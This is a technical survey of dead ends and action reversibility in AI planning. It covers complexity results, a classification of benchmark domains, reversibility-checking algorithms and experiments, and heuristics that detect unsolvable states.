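Hoffmann and Nebel proved that deciding whether a task has no dead ends is also PSPACE-complete. Their reduction takes an arbitrary task and adds one action that is applicable in every state and restores the initial state. If the original task has a plan, the new task has no dead ends, because one can always return to the initial state and follow the plan. If the original task has no plan, the initial state is a dead end. Polynomial memory is enough because an algorithm can guess a state, then check that it is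 reachable and that the goal is unreachable from it.

The added action also makes the whole task reversible, so every action in it can be undone. Yet deciding whether the task has dead ends is still as hard as planning, because it requires finding out whether a plan exists from the initial state.

### Hard problems and easy domains

All these results concern the hardest inputs. Unless P = PSPACE, no program can answer the PSPACE-complete questions both correctly and in polynomial time for every domain. But a domain written to describe trucks or servers may look nothing like the ones in the proofs. Hoffmann and Nebel observed in 2001 that in nearly all the planning benchmark domains, a program could in principle find a plan in polynomial time, although not necessarily the shortest one. Many tasks also passed a polynomial-time test based on inverse actions, and passing it proves that a task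 has no dead ends.

It can be hard to tell from the form of a domain's actions whether planning in it is easy. According to *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (2026), the complexity of planning was still unknown even when each action has at most one precondition and one effect. Nobody had proved that this problem is in NP or that it is PSPACE-hard.

To deal with the hard cases, Morak and colleagues proposed incomplete algorithms, which find reverse plans for only some of the relevant states. An agent that uses such an algorithm needs a rule for actions the algorithm leaves undecided. The agent may cause permanent damage if it assumes these actions are reversible, but assuming they are irreversible may keep it from doing harmless work.

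Eiter and colleagues take another approach, doing the slow computation before the agent starts work by building a library of reverse plans. Finding a reversal during execution is then fast, and in some cases takes only linear time. But the library depends on the domain, so adding or changing actions can require repeating some of the computation.

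## Which benchmark domains contain dead ends

Deciding whether a task has dead ends is PSPACE-complete, but a person can often settle the question by hand for a well-understood domain. In *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works*, Hoffmann did this for 30 domains, including all those from the first four international planning competitions. Each proof covers every solvable task in the domain, however many trucks or blocks it has.

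### Four classes of state space

Hoffmann asked whether a domain has dead ends and, if so, whether a heuristic called h⁺ detects them. This heuristic is the length of a shortest plan for the delete relaxation, the simplified task in which actions never make facts false. If even the simplified task has no plan, h⁺ is infinite and the state is a dead end. Computing h⁺ exactly is NP-hard, but FF's cheaper approximation is infinite in exactly the same states, so the classification holds for FF as well. Hoffmann calls a state space

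- undirected if, whenever an action leads from one state to another, a single action leads straight back
- harmless if some step has no such direct return, but there are no dead ends
- recognized if there are dead ends and h⁺ is infinite in all of them
- unrecognized if h⁺ is finite in at least one dead end.

The 30 domains divide as follows.

| Class | Domains | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Undirected | Blocksworld (with and without a robot arm), Briefcaseworld, Depots, Driverlog, Ferry, Fridge, Gripper, Hanoi, Logistics | 10 |
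| Harmless | Grid, Miconic-SIMPLE, Miconic-STRIPS, Movie, Pipesworld, PSR, Satellite, Simple-Tsp, Tireworld, ZenoTravel | 10 |
| Recognized | Dining-Philosophers, Optical-Telegraph, Rovers, Schedule | 4 |
| Unrecognized | Airport, Assembly, Freecell, Miconic-ADL, Mprime, Mystery | 6 |

Ferry is undirected because the ferry can always sail back, and a car that has boarded can leave again at the same place. In Grid, a robot carries keys and opens locked positions. Opening a lock is irreversible, but the domain is harmless because nothing in it ever requires a closed lock. ZenoTravel is also harmless rather than undirected, even though its actions are reversible, because an aircraft may have to refuel on the way to restoring the original state.

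In Rovers, vehicles on another planet collect soil and rock samples and send the data to a lander. Each sample can be collected only once. If a rover that can't reach the lander takes a sample, no other rover can collect it and send its data. Ignoring delete lists from then on doesn't bring the sample back or open a route to the lander, so h⁺ is infinite.

In Mystery, trucks deliver parcels with limited fuel, and the delete relaxation misses some of the dead ends. Suppose a truck is in town A, one parcel has to go from A to B, and another from B to A. Each town has one unit of fuel, and every trip uses a unit from the town the truck leaves. If the truck drives to B empty, the task becomes unsolvable. The truck can still take the second parcel to A, but A then has no fuel for the trip back with the first one. In the relaxation, the truck still counts as being in B after it drives to A. It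 can therefore load the first parcel in A and unload it in B without a second trip, so h⁺ has the finite value 5.

A planner may not detect such a mistake for a long time. Hoffmann measures the depth of an unrecognized dead end by counting the unrecognized dead ends reachable from it without passing through any other kind of state. In all six domains of the last class, this number has no upper limit. In Mystery, the planner can deliver any number of other parcels after one is stranded. The relaxation also misses dead ends in Airport and Freecell. Two planes facing each other on a taxiway can't pass, but in the relaxation the space between them stays free and they move through each other. In Freecell, a solitaire game, a relaxed plan can store every card in the same free cell.

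The table classifies each domain by its worst case. As *Engineering Benchmarks for Planning* (2011) explains, one unrecognized dead end in one task is enough to put the whole domain in the last class. Competition tasks can be much milder. Only one of the Assembly tasks from the first competition has the cyclic ordering constraints that cause dead ends in that domain, and FF solved even the largest task within half a second of search. In the Airport tasks, planes can block each other only near the parking areas. Two of the four recognized domains, Dining-Philosophers and Optical-Telegraph, have dead ends only because of apparent bugs in their encoding of message queues and blocked processes. Fixing these bugs would make both domains harmless and reduce the number of domains with dead ends from ten to eight.

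### Proving that there are no dead ends

For seven of the undirected domains, the proof is to check that every action has an inverse. In the other three, each action has an obvious reverse, but the actions' lists of facts don't quite meet the formal definition of an inverse.

Four of the harmless domains (Movie, Miconic-STRIPS, Simple-Tsp and Tireworld) satisfy the weaker condition that every action is either at least invertible or, like inflating a wheel, never needs undoing. To show that the goal is reachable from an arbitrary state, Hoffmann goes backwards through the actions that led there, undoing those that have an inverse and leaving the others in effect. The result is a state similar to the initial one, from which any plan for the original task works if one skips the actions still in effect. In Tireworld, wheels that are already inflated stay inflated, and the plan doesn't inflate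 them again.

These two general tests directly cover 11 of the 20 domains without dead ends. The other nine needed separate arguments. In PSR, where the task is to restore power in a faulty electricity network, one can always open all the breakers, set the other devices correctly and then close the breakers needed. A program that only compares lists of facts would not find this argument.

### Why the classes matter to a planner

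Hoffmann and Nebel call FF's greedy search, which never backtracks, enforced hill-climbing. They prove that it succeeds in every task without dead ends. From each state, it searches breadth-first for a state with a lower heuristic value. If it starts from a state whose value is above zero and finds no such state, it has examined every state reachable from there. None of these is a goal state, because a goal state has the value zero and would have counted as an improvement. The planner is therefore in a dead end.

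The argument also works if there are dead ends but the heuristic recognizes all of them. The method only commits to states with a lower value than the current one, so it never commits to a state valued at infinity. As long as the task is solvable and only goal states have the value zero, enforced hill-climbing can therefore fail only in the unrecognized class. (In practice FF also skips actions that look unhelpful, and with this shortcut the guarantee no longer holds.)

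Hoffmann and Nebel tried restarting the method with random choices after it failed, but found no task in which one restart did significantly better than the one before. They concluded that the tasks it fails on have so many dead ends that random choices don't help. FF therefore falls back on best-first search. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) describes such algorithms as complete and unaffected by dead ends. Dead ends don't prevent them from finding a plan, but do affect how long they take.

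The guarantee for enforced hill-climbing also doesn't limit how long the search takes. Blocksworld with a robot arm has no dead ends, yet it is among the hardest domains for FF. If the goal is to move a tower of *n* blocks onto another block, the planner has to take the whole tower apart before h⁺ improves, so the search gets deeper as the tower grows. In 12 of the 30 domains, a better state is always within a fixed number of steps, whatever the size of the task, so enforced hill-climbing with h⁺ takes only polynomial time. Two of these 12, Schedule and Dining-Philosophers, have dead ends.

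### Automating the analysis

Proofs by hand require a new proof for every domain. *Analyzing Search Topology Without Running Any Search* (Hoffmann, 2014) presents TorchLight, a program that automates part of the work. It looks for local minima, which are states from which the planner can't reach a better heuristic value without first accepting a worse one.

TorchLight describes states by variables such as a truck's position and examines a version of the causal graph, which has an arrow from one variable to another if changing the second may require a particular value of the first. In Logistics, loading a package depends on where the truck is, but driving the truck doesn't depend on the packages, so the graph has no cycles. The basic theorem is that h⁺ has no local minima if the graph has no cycles and every change to a variable can be reversed under the same conditions, without side effects.

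Hoffmann illustrates the reason with a car that needs two people to push-start it. While the people walk to the car, h⁺ doesn't rise, because a relaxed plan can replace each step they take with the step back. Once both arrive, pushing the car removes one action from the relaxed plan, so h⁺ falls.

Hoffmann sets dead ends aside here because simple tests for their absence already existed. But a successful proof still shows that from every state with a finite heuristic value above zero, the planner can reach a state with a lower value. Repeating this leads to the goal, so every state with a finite value is solvable and the heuristic recognizes every dead end.

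Hoffmann ran TorchLight on 1,160 tasks from 37 domains. The analysis that proves a whole task has no local minima succeeded on all tasks from Logistics, Miconic-STRIPS, Movie and Simple-Tsp, and on none from the other 33 domains. A more permissive analysis examines individual states sampled by random walks from the initial state. It can be wrong because it relies on relaxed plans that may not be the shortest. With 1,000 states per task, it reported no local minimum in 100 percent of the states in Ferry and Gripper and 98 percent in Satellite, but only 36 percent in Mystery, 27 percent in Blocksworld with an arm and 1 percent in Trucks, a delivery domain with strict deadlines. A simple search around each sampled state gave similar figures in 26 of the 37 domains.

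The random walks also show how easily a planner without any guidance runs into dead ends. The share of sampled states in which the heuristic was infinite was

- 97 percent or more in Airport, Trucks and Optical-Telegraph
- 54 percent in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes
- 47 percent in Mystery
- 35 percent in Freecell
- zero in 22 domains, including Rovers.

These figures leave out unrecognized dead ends, so the true shares may be higher. They also depend on the length of the walks, since a walk that enters a dead end never leaves it. Random moves almost always lead to a dead end in the Airport tasks from the competition, but heuristic planners did very well on these tasks because a planner with reasonable heuristic guidance rarely enters one.

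In the version of Pipesworld with limited tanks, 9 percent of the sampled states had no relaxed plan and were therefore dead ends, although Hoffmann classifies this version as harmless. Either some of the tasks have no solution, in which case the classification doesn't apply to them, or the proof doesn't carry over to limited tanks.

These numbers describe benchmarks and don't estimate how common irreversible actions are in the world. Researchers wrote the domains to test planners, and the competitions mainly tested how well planners find plans, so the survey considers only solvable tasks. Thirteen of the 30 domains are about transport, where a vehicle can usually drive back and unload its cargo. Adding ten more variants of Logistics would have lowered the share of domains with dead ends from a third to a quarter. The survey is better evidence of what causes dead ends. In its domains, they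 come from fuel that can't be replaced, space that fills up, samples that exist only once, and constraints on the order of steps, all of which also occur outside benchmarks.

### Domains with scarce resources

How much waste a task tolerates matters to a planner, not just whether the domain allows dead ends. In *Resource-Constrained Planning* (2012), Nakhost, Hoffmann and Müller measure this tolerance with a number *C*, the largest factor by which one can divide the initial supply without making the task unsolvable. If a truck starts with 30 units of fuel and needs at least 20, then *C* = 1.5. At *C* = 1, wasting a single unit leads to a dead end. With several resources, all the supplies are divided by the same factor.

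To construct tasks with a chosen *C*, one has to know the minimum consumption, so Nakhost and colleagues needed a specialized optimal solver for each domain. They used three domains:

- NoMystery, in which each truck has its own limited supply of fuel
- TPP, in which a buyer with a fixed budget visits markets with different prices
- Rovers, with limited energy and without the action that recharges a rover.

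In the Rovers domain, dead ends can depend heavily on one action, recharging. The version in Hoffmann's survey has dead ends only because of samples that never reach the lander. *TALplanner in IPC-2002* (2011) describes a version with energy, in which rovers can recharge only at sunlit places and may get stuck in the shade. Without recharging, every wasteful move brings a rover closer to a dead end, wherever the rover is.

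Planners based on the delete relaxation did much worse as *C* approached 1, as expected, because a relaxed plan never uses up resources. Nakhost and colleagues got better results by modifying Arvand, a planner that tries many random sequences of actions, evaluates only the states where they end and continues from the best one. If a sequence wastes too much fuel, everything Arvand does afterwards is useless until it restarts. The modified planner, Arvand2, begins each new sequence at a random point along its current path, so it can return to a state before the waste occurred. When it restarts, it often resumes from the middle of a promising earlier attempt. Arvand2 outperformed almost all the other planners in nearly all cases with *C* close to 1.

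### Dead ends in recent test problems

*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) uses 11 PDDL domains to generate training data for models that score individual reasoning steps. It names four of them, VisitGrid, Sokoban, Rooms and Spanner, as domains that often involve irreversible actions. A step that leads to a dead end gets a reward of 0.25, one that forces the planner to return to an earlier state gets 0.5, and an action whose preconditions don't hold gets 0. This order makes sense for judging whether a step is valid, but for an agent acting in the world, a dead end should score lower than a failed command, because a failed command usually changes nothing and a dead end can't be undone.

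By the usual definition in planning, some pushes in Sokoban are reversible. On an open floor, the player can walk around a box after pushing it, push it back and return to the starting position, which restores the original state exactly. A push into a corner is irreversible, but it may be the right move if the box belongs there. *PACE* (2026) contrasts Sokoban with a sliding puzzle in which the player can take back every mistake. It describes pushes in Sokoban as irreversible because the player can't pull a box, which is too strong by the usual definition.

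## Experiments with programs that check reversibility

Whether the player can undo a push in Sokoban depends on where the other boxes are. A program that tries to prove an action is reversible in every state that allows it must therefore account for every possible arrangement of everything else. Trying them one at a time soon becomes infeasible. Daum and colleagues instead treat the state before the action as unknown and use a planner to search for a single plan that works for all the possibilities.

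### Planning a way back from an unknown state

The experiments use contingent planning, in which the initial state may be any one of a given set. A contingent plan can include observations and branch on their results, so it is a tree rather than a sequence. An ordinary action may appear at a point in the tree only if it is applicable in every state still possible there.

To check an action *a*, the program looks at what we can know about each fact just after *a*:

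- If *a* requires the fact, we know its value both before and after *a*.
- If *a* sets the fact without requiring it, we know its value afterwards but not before. These are the overwritten facts.
- If *a* doesn't mention the fact, its value is unknown, but *a* hasn't changed it. These are the environment facts.

For each environment fact *p*, the program adds three facts to the planning task. Two record whether *p* was true or false before action *a*, and the third, "ok-*p*", means that *p* now has its old value. At the start, every "ok" fact is true. When a later action adds *p*, "ok-*p*" becomes true if *p* was originally true and false otherwise. Deleting *p* has the opposite effect. The goal is that the precondition of *a* holds again, all the "ok" facts are true and the overwritten facts have their old values.

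Those old values are unknown, so the program creates a separate planning task for each combination of them. With *k* overwritten facts, there are 2^*k* tasks, but most actions overwrite only a few facts. Daum and colleagues prove that *a* is universally reversible exactly when every task has a plan.

After delete-file, the file is gone and there may or may not be a backup. A plan to undo the deletion can't begin with restore, which is applicable only if there is a backup. It can begin by observing whether there is one, and apply restore if so. But if there is no backup, no action is applicable, so the task has no plan and delete-file is not universally reversible.

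Restore overwrites the fact "file", so the program creates two tasks, one for when the file already existed and one for when it didn't. The empty plan solves the first and delete-file solves the second, so restore is universally reversible.

An undo plan may have to branch even when the action can always be undone. In Satellite, for example, the turns needed to recalibrate an instrument after switching it off depend on where the satellite was pointing. The undo plan that the planner found has 20 ordinary actions and 6 observations, and the observations split it into seven branches. This plan exists only if the program also gives the planner the constraint that the satellite always points somewhere. Otherwise, one branch would have to cover a satellite that points nowhere and so can't calibrate its instruments.

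Branching can also be necessary to avoid side effects. Suppose *a* deletes *p*, and two other actions can add it back, but one of them also adds *q* and the other deletes *q*. The right choice then depends on whether *q* was true before.

A simpler version of the translation checks whether an action is rectifiable, meaning that a plan can get back to a state where at least the old facts hold. The plan may make additional facts true, so the program no longer has to record which facts were false. A single task in which all the overwritten facts were true is also enough, because this case leaves the most to restore.

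### Results on competition domains

Daum and colleagues tested rectifiability, which they consider more relevant in practice than exact reversibility. They took 35 domains from the planning competitions between 1998 and 2014 and chose four tasks of different sizes from each. They set aside every ground action that passed the syntactic test for at-least-invertible actions, then randomly picked up to 50 of the remaining ground actions per schema. This produced 48,800 contingent planning tasks. They gave the planner, Contingent-FF, ten minutes and 4 GB of memory for each task. They also gave it facts about reachable states, such as that an object is never in two places at once, so that it could ignore many impossible states.

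| Result | Domains | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Every action is at least invertible | Blocksworld, Driverlog, Elevators, Gripper, Logistics, Miconic, Movie, Transport, VisitAll | 9 |
| The planner found undo plans | Miconic, Satellite, Scanalyzer, ZenoTravel | 4 |
| The planner proved many actions non-rectifiable | Barman, Childsnack, Depots, Floortile, Freecell, GED, Grid, Hiking, NoMystery, Parking, PegSol, Rovers, Sokoban, Storage, Thoughtful, TPP, Woodworking | 17 |
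| Little or no gain over the syntactic test | Mprime, Pipesworld (two versions), Tetris | 4 |
| Tasks too large for the planner to read | Tidybot | 1 |

(The paper lists Miconic in both of the first two groups, but its detailed results place it in the second.)

An action is "non-rectifiable" here if there is at least one state in which it cannot be undone. Every sampled push in Sokoban was non-rectifiable in this sense, although the player can undo many pushes in practice. So was every drive in NoMystery, where fuel is limited. In ZenoTravel, where aircraft can refuel, the planner proved that every flight it examined was rectifiable, with undo plans of three actions on average.

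In six of the 17 domains with many negative results, the planner reliably reached a result. In the other 11, its success depended on the action and the size of the task. In Grid, for example, it proved that unlocking is non-rectifiable but reached no result for moving the robot. It usually found undo plans in less than a second. The exceptions were the plans for undoing switching an instrument on or off in Satellite, which each took more than four minutes to find and were found in only one of the four tasks.

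Very few of the negative results came from an exhaustive search for a plan. The planner produced 52 percent of them in preprocessing, taking a tenth of a second on average. In these cases, the goal is unreachable even if no action deletes anything and all the unknown facts are true. Delete-file would be one of these cases if we removed restore from the domain, because no action could then create a file.

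Another 47 percent of the negative results came from the heuristic value of the starting situation and took about six seconds on average. In these cases, the delete relaxation has no plan for at least one combination of the unknown facts, as with delete-file when there is no backup. Only 1 percent required a search. The method is therefore good at detecting that something is permanently lost. It is much weaker when each fact can be restored separately but not all of them together, because the delete relaxation ignores such conflicts.

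Still, these proofs cover far more states than a program could check individually. The cases that Contingent-FF settled had an average of 93 relevant environment facts, and 93 facts allow about 10^28 combinations. Some of the other cases may have gone unsettled because of the planner's limits rather than the domain itself. A second planner, CLG, did worse almost everywhere, but for one Woodworking action it proved 29 percent of the ground actions non-rectifiable, compared with 9 percent for Contingent-FF.

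A negative result can also be misleading. In GED, a domain about rearranging genomes, all actions are reversible in every reachable state, but the planner reported many of them as non-rectifiable, including every "begin-cut" action in the sample. This happened because the facts about reachable states did not exclude every impossible state, and actions could not be reversed in some of those that remained. Positive results don't have this problem, because a plan that works for a larger set of states also works for the reachable ones.

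The experiments left out the at-least-invertible actions and sampled from the rest, so they don't show what share of actions is irreversible. *On domain generators for the evaluation of action reversibility in STRIPS* (Schwartz, Boockmann and Martin, 2024) cites them as finding that most actions in the competition domains are not reversible, which the data don't establish.

### Finding out when an action can be undone

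For delete-file, "yes, if there is a backup" is a more useful answer than "no". To get such answers, Daum and colleagues add an action called "give up", which achieves the goal immediately but at a high cost. The cost of an observation includes the average cost of its two branches. Suppose giving up costs 10 and every other step costs 1. After delete-file, giving up immediately costs 10. Observing whether there is a backup, then either restoring the file or giving up, costs 1 + (1 + 10)/2 = 6.5. The lowest-cost plan therefore restores the file if there is a backup. If we used the sum or the maximum of the branch costs instead of the average, giving up immediately would have the lowest cost.

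The theorem behind this method requires an enormous cost for giving up, which made the search infeasible. Daum and colleagues set the cost to 3 instead and found partial undo plans for actions in five domains. In four of these domains, the plan included one observation and undid the action for one of its two results. In Woodworking, the plan included two observations and undid the action in three of the four cases. These are fractions of the plan's branches, so they don't measure how often an agent could undo the action. Daum and colleagues consider better methods for partial checks the most important open challenge.

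One of the incomplete algorithms that Morak and colleagues proposed in 2020 addresses the same question more directly. It constructs a reverse plan step by step and works out the condition φ under which the plan works. To do so, it keeps track of which facts must now be true, which must now be false, and which it has had to assume:

1. Start with the facts whose values are known just after the action.
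2. Choose any action whose precondition contains no fact known to be false. If the truth of a precondition is unknown, assume that it is true.
3. Apply the chosen action and update the known facts.
4. Stop when the precondition of the original action is known to hold again and no assumed fact is known to be false. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

The condition φ then consists of the facts known to be true at the end, the assumed facts, and the negations of the facts known to be false. For delete-file, the algorithm runs as follows.

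| | Known true | Known false | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After delete-file | none | file | none |
| After restore | file | none | backup |

Both make-backup and delete-file require the file, so the algorithm can only choose restore. It then stops and returns the reverse plan "restore" with the condition "file and backup", which it derived from the action definitions.

The condition also accounts for side effects. If restore added an entry to a log, the entry would be known to exist at the end, so its existence would become part of φ. This is correct, because restore would then recover the original state only if the entry was already there.

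The algorithm is less helpful for restore itself. After restore, both the file and the backup exist. The precondition "backup" already holds, so the algorithm stops immediately and returns an empty reverse plan with the condition "file and backup". This is correct but covers only the case where restore changed nothing. A program would have to continue after the first answer to find that delete-file undoes restore when the file was missing.

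Schwartz and colleagues describe the algorithm as sound but not complete. Chrpa and colleagues interpret a failure of the algorithm as proof that the action is universally irreversible, but this holds only if every possible series of choices fails, because a different choice in step 2 might have led to a reverse plan.

### Encodings in logic programming

In *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021), Faber, Morak and Chrpa use existing logic program solvers for the search. In answer set programming, a programmer writes rules that describe a solution, and a solver looks for sets of facts, called answer sets, that satisfy them. Here the rules describe a sequence of actions of a given length, the states it passes through and the requirement that the last state equal the first.

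One example domain has two facts, f0 and f1, and three actions. The action del-all requires both facts and deletes them, add-f0 has no precondition, and add-f1 requires f0. Of the 27 sequences of three actions, nine begin with del-all. Only one of these nine, del-all followed by add-f0 and add-f1, returns to the original state.

The simple encoding checks universal uniform reversibility. These reverse plans involve only facts from the action's precondition, so the solver has to simulate each sequence from only one state. A more general encoding handles uniform φ-reversibility, where one plan may have to work for many states.

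In plain answer set programming, each answer set describes just one possibility, so the statement "there is a plan that works for every state" is awkward to express. Epistemic logic programs can also refer to what is true in all answer sets. Their solutions, called world views, are collections of answer sets, so a world view can represent a plan and its answer sets the different initial states. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set Programming with Quantifiers* uses another extension, which lets programmers put "there is" and "for every" in front of a program. The solver for this language was still a prototype when the paper appeared in 2022.

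All these encodings require the length of the reverse plan to be set in advance. One can try increasing lengths until a plan is found, but failing to find a plan of 20 steps doesn't rule out a plan of 21.

### How the test domains affect the results

Schwartz and colleagues argue that competition domains are poor tests for such programs because the reverse plans are short, often only a single action. Competition tasks are hard mainly because of their initial states and goals, which don't matter for φ-reversibility. Faber and colleagues had instead tested their encodings on larger versions of the example with f0 and f1. In the largest version that Schwartz and colleagues used, del-all deletes 501 facts, and the reverse plan has to add them back one by one in the right order.

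Schwartz and colleagues implemented the algorithm of Morak and colleagues in two ways. Breadth-first search examines all short plans before longer ones, while depth-first search follows one plan as far as it can before trying another. They compared both with the logic programs, allowing two minutes per run, and found that small changes to the domain changed which program was fastest:

- In the original domains, both searches were usually faster than the logic programs. Only one action is useful at each step, so the searches have nothing else to explore.
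- In a second version, each action that adds a fact also deletes all the earlier ones, so restoring ten facts takes 55 steps. Depth-first search did best because every path eventually succeeds. Breadth-first search was slower than even the simple logic program.
- In a third version, del-all also requires a token, which another action can destroy permanently. A search may notice the loss only after it has restored everything else. The logic programs were faster than both searches and used less memory.

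Schwartz and colleagues then generated domains from random networks with 2,000 to 6,000 nodes, in which reversing the action means finding a path. When they connected each new node to five existing nodes instead of one, the searches took almost ten times as long, while the simple logic program was hardly affected. But they had adapted the domains so that the simple program could solve them, which gave it an advantage. It checks only universal uniform reversibility, while the two searches solve the more general problem of uniform φ-reversibility. The logic programs for the general problem had been consistently slower than the simple one in the first experiments, so Schwartz and colleagues left them out of the later ones.

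A reverse plan always exists in these generated domains, so the experiments measure how quickly a program finds it and don't test whether a program can prove that an action is irreversible. The competition domains are more informative about proving irreversibility, since most of the tests that Contingent-FF settled there had negative results.

### What an agent could rely on

The methods differ in the question they answer and in what a failure to find a reverse plan means.

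| Method | What a positive result proves | What a negative result means | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic test | One action restores at least the old facts | A longer plan may still exist | Comparing lists of facts |
| Contingent planning | There is a way back from every state considered | At least one state has no way back, but it may be impossible | Searching with many unknown facts |
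| Algorithm that constructs φ | One plan works in all states that satisfy φ | The action is universally irreversible, if every choice fails | Trying many action sequences |
| Simple logic program | One plan works in every state | There is no such plan of the chosen length | Long reverse plans |

Contingent planning gives the most complete answers, but Chrpa and colleagues point out that it is EXPSPACE-hard in general. Checking universal uniform reversibility takes less computation, especially for actions with short preconditions. An agent could therefore run the less demanding tests first and use contingent planning only for actions those tests leave undecided.

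Fewer tests may also be enough. Daum and colleagues checked up to 50 ground actions per schema in each task. In 2026, Morak and colleagues proved a theorem on lifted planning which implies that checking one ground action per schema is enough for universal uniform reversibility. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't measure how much time this would save.

If an agent asks permission before doing anything irreversible, mistaking a reversible action for an irreversible one only leads to an unnecessary question, while the opposite mistake can lead to data loss. None of these methods makes the second mistake if the model is correct and the programs have no bugs. But benchmarks can't test whether a model is correct, because a benchmark domain doesn't describe a real system that it could be checked against. If the model of a real command omits a side effect, the program may find a reverse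 plan that restores every fact in the model but doesn't undo the side effect. Finding out how often this happens would require running commands and their reverse plans on a real system, then comparing its final state with its original one.

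## Heuristics that prove a state is a dead end

A state is a dead end if a simplified version of the task has no plan from it, provided that every plan for the original task also works in the simplified one. Contingent-FF settled almost all of its negative results this way, without a search. A finite heuristic value does not prove that a state is solvable, because a plan for the simplified task may depend on what the simplification left out.

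### When an infinite value can be wrong

A heuristic is safe if it is infinite only in dead ends. Helmert explains that the causal graph heuristic, which his planner Fast Downward uses, is not safe. This heuristic computes the cost of changing one variable at a time, and it keeps only the lowest-cost way to reach each value of that variable.

Suppose a robot with a straight wire has to pass through two doors. It can open the first with a bent wire or by removing the hinges, which takes two steps. The second door needs a straight wire, and no action straightens a bent one. Bending the wire takes only one step, so the heuristic chooses that for the first door. It then finds no way to open the second door and returns infinity, although the robot could have removed the hinges and kept the wire straight.

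Fast Downward nevertheless treats such states as dead ends, because Helmert found these errors to be rare. If every state left to explore has an infinite value, the planner runs a safe test to check that they are all dead ends. If the test doesn't confirm this, the planner starts again with the FF heuristic, which is safe, so a mistake would lead to little more than a restart. Helmert never saw the causal graph heuristic fail on a solvable task.

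Admissible heuristics, which never overestimate the cost of reaching the goal, are always safe, since an infinite estimate would be too high for any state from which a plan exists. *LeanPlan* (2026) uses heuristics written by language models, together with proofs of their admissibility in the proof language Lean. The proofs apply only to tasks that meet certain conditions. In Blocksworld, for example, the blocks must start in proper towers, with no block resting on two others. A correct heuristic can still have a faulty implementation. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, show how a planner can record a proof of its conclusions for an independent program to check. With pattern databases, a kind of heuristic explained below, recording the proof multiplies the running time by at most a constant factor.

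### One unit of fuel for two jobs

A small example shows how the methods differ. Two jobs each use up one unit of fuel, and only one unit is available. The goal is to have done both jobs.

| Action | Needs | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| do-1 | fuel | done-1, empty | fuel, todo-1 |
| do-2 | fuel | done-2, empty | fuel, todo-2 |

The task starts with the facts "fuel", "todo-1" and "todo-2", which correspond to three variables with two values each. The tank is full or empty, and each job is done or still to do. The starting state is a dead end because whichever job is done first uses the fuel that the other needs.

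The delete relaxation doesn't detect this dead end. Without delete lists, do-1 leaves the fuel in place, so do-2 can follow, and the relaxed task has a two-step plan. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* calls such a starting state an unrecognized dead end. In the real task, the fuel is gone after the first job. No action is applicable from there even in the relaxation, so the heuristic value becomes infinite one step late.

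The delay grows with the amount of fuel. With 20 units and 21 jobs, the planner can reach 2^21 − 1 = 2,097,151 states even if it never repeats a job. All of them are dead ends, but the relaxation detects only the 21 in which the tank is empty.

This test takes little computation. The program starts with the facts that are true in the state, adds the effects of every applicable action, and repeats this until nothing new appears. If a goal fact is still missing, the state is a dead end. *“Distance”? Who Cares?* (Hoffmann, Kissmann and Torralba, 2014) points out that heuristics based on relaxed plans detect no more dead ends than the much simpler h^max, which estimates the cost of a set of facts as the highest cost of any fact in it.

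### Tracking pairs of facts

In the fuel example, each goal fact is achievable but the pair is not. Critical-path heuristics, written h^*m*, can detect this because they estimate the cost of sets of up to *m* facts. Haslum, Bonet and Geffner (2005), in *New Admissible Heuristics for Domain-Independent Planning*, define them by working backwards from the goal. For a set of facts *G* and a current state *s*, the value h^*m*(*G*) is

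- 0, if all the facts in *G* are true in *s*
- otherwise, if *G* has at most *m* facts, the minimum of cost(*a*) + h^*m*((*G* \ add(*a*)) ∪ pre(*a*)) over all actions *a* that delete nothing in *G*
- otherwise, the maximum of h^*m* over all subsets of *G* with at most *m* facts.

The expression (*G* \ add(*a*)) ∪ pre(*a*) lists what must be true before *a* for *G* to be true afterwards. With *m* = 1 the definition gives h^max, which is 1 in the starting state of the example. With *m* = 2 the calculation runs as follows:

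1. The goal is the pair "done-1, done-2", which isn't true at the start. The last action must be do-1 or do-2.
2. If it is do-1, the pair "done-2, fuel" must be true beforehand.
3. That pair isn't true at the start either, and both actions delete fuel. No action can therefore come last in a sequence that achieves the pair, so its value is infinite.
4. If the last action is do-2, the same argument applies to "done-1, fuel".
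5. Both options are infinite, so h^2 of the goal is infinite.

Raising the parameter *m* detects more dead ends but takes more time. A task with 1,000 facts has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples, and Haslum and colleagues note that in practice *m* is typically at most 2. The values also depend on the current state, so a planner that searches forward must recalculate them for every state it examines. Lipovetzky, Muise and Geffner (2016), in *Traps, Invariants, and Dead-Ends*, timed a search that expanded 10,000 states. In ParcPrinter, a domain about controlling a large printer, the search took 6 seconds with h^1 and 1,363 seconds with h^2. Planners have therefore mainly used h^2 to test whether the initial state is a dead end.

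### Leaving out variables

Projections, which keep only some of a task's variables, can reveal dead ends as well as irreversible actions. A pattern database covers one projection, whose chosen variables are called the pattern. For each state of that projection, it stores the distance to the goal, or infinity if there is no path. During the search, the planner only has to look up the stored value, but the database grows exponentially with the number of variables in the pattern.

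In the fuel example, no pattern of two variables proves the dead end. With only the fuel and job 1, doing job 1 achieves the part of the goal that the pattern keeps. With only the two jobs, the actions no longer need fuel, so they can complete both jobs. Only the pattern with all three variables, which is the entire task, gives infinity.

Choosing a good pattern is difficult. Bäckström, Jonsson and Ståhlberg (2013), in *Fast Detection of Unsolvable Planning Instances Using Local Consistency*, avoid the choice by trying every set of one variable, then every set of two, and so on up to size *k*. If any of the resulting projections has no plan, the task is unsolvable. For *n* variables with at most *d* values each and *A* actions, checking the sets of size *k* takes time proportional to at most

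C(*n*, *k*) · *d*^(2*k*) · *A*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of sets of size *k*. With 50 variables, there are 1,225 sets of size 2 and almost 16 million of size 6. The program can skip sets that contain no goal variable and sets that split into unconnected parts.

Consistency checking works well when a small part of a large task is impossible. In one test task, a truck that can carry only one package must deliver two packages along a one-way road. In the same task, a second truck must deliver eight packages among eight connected places, which is easy but allows a huge number of states. The ordinary planners never finished exploring these states. Consistency checking found four variables that can't be made consistent with each other and finished in about a tenth of a second.

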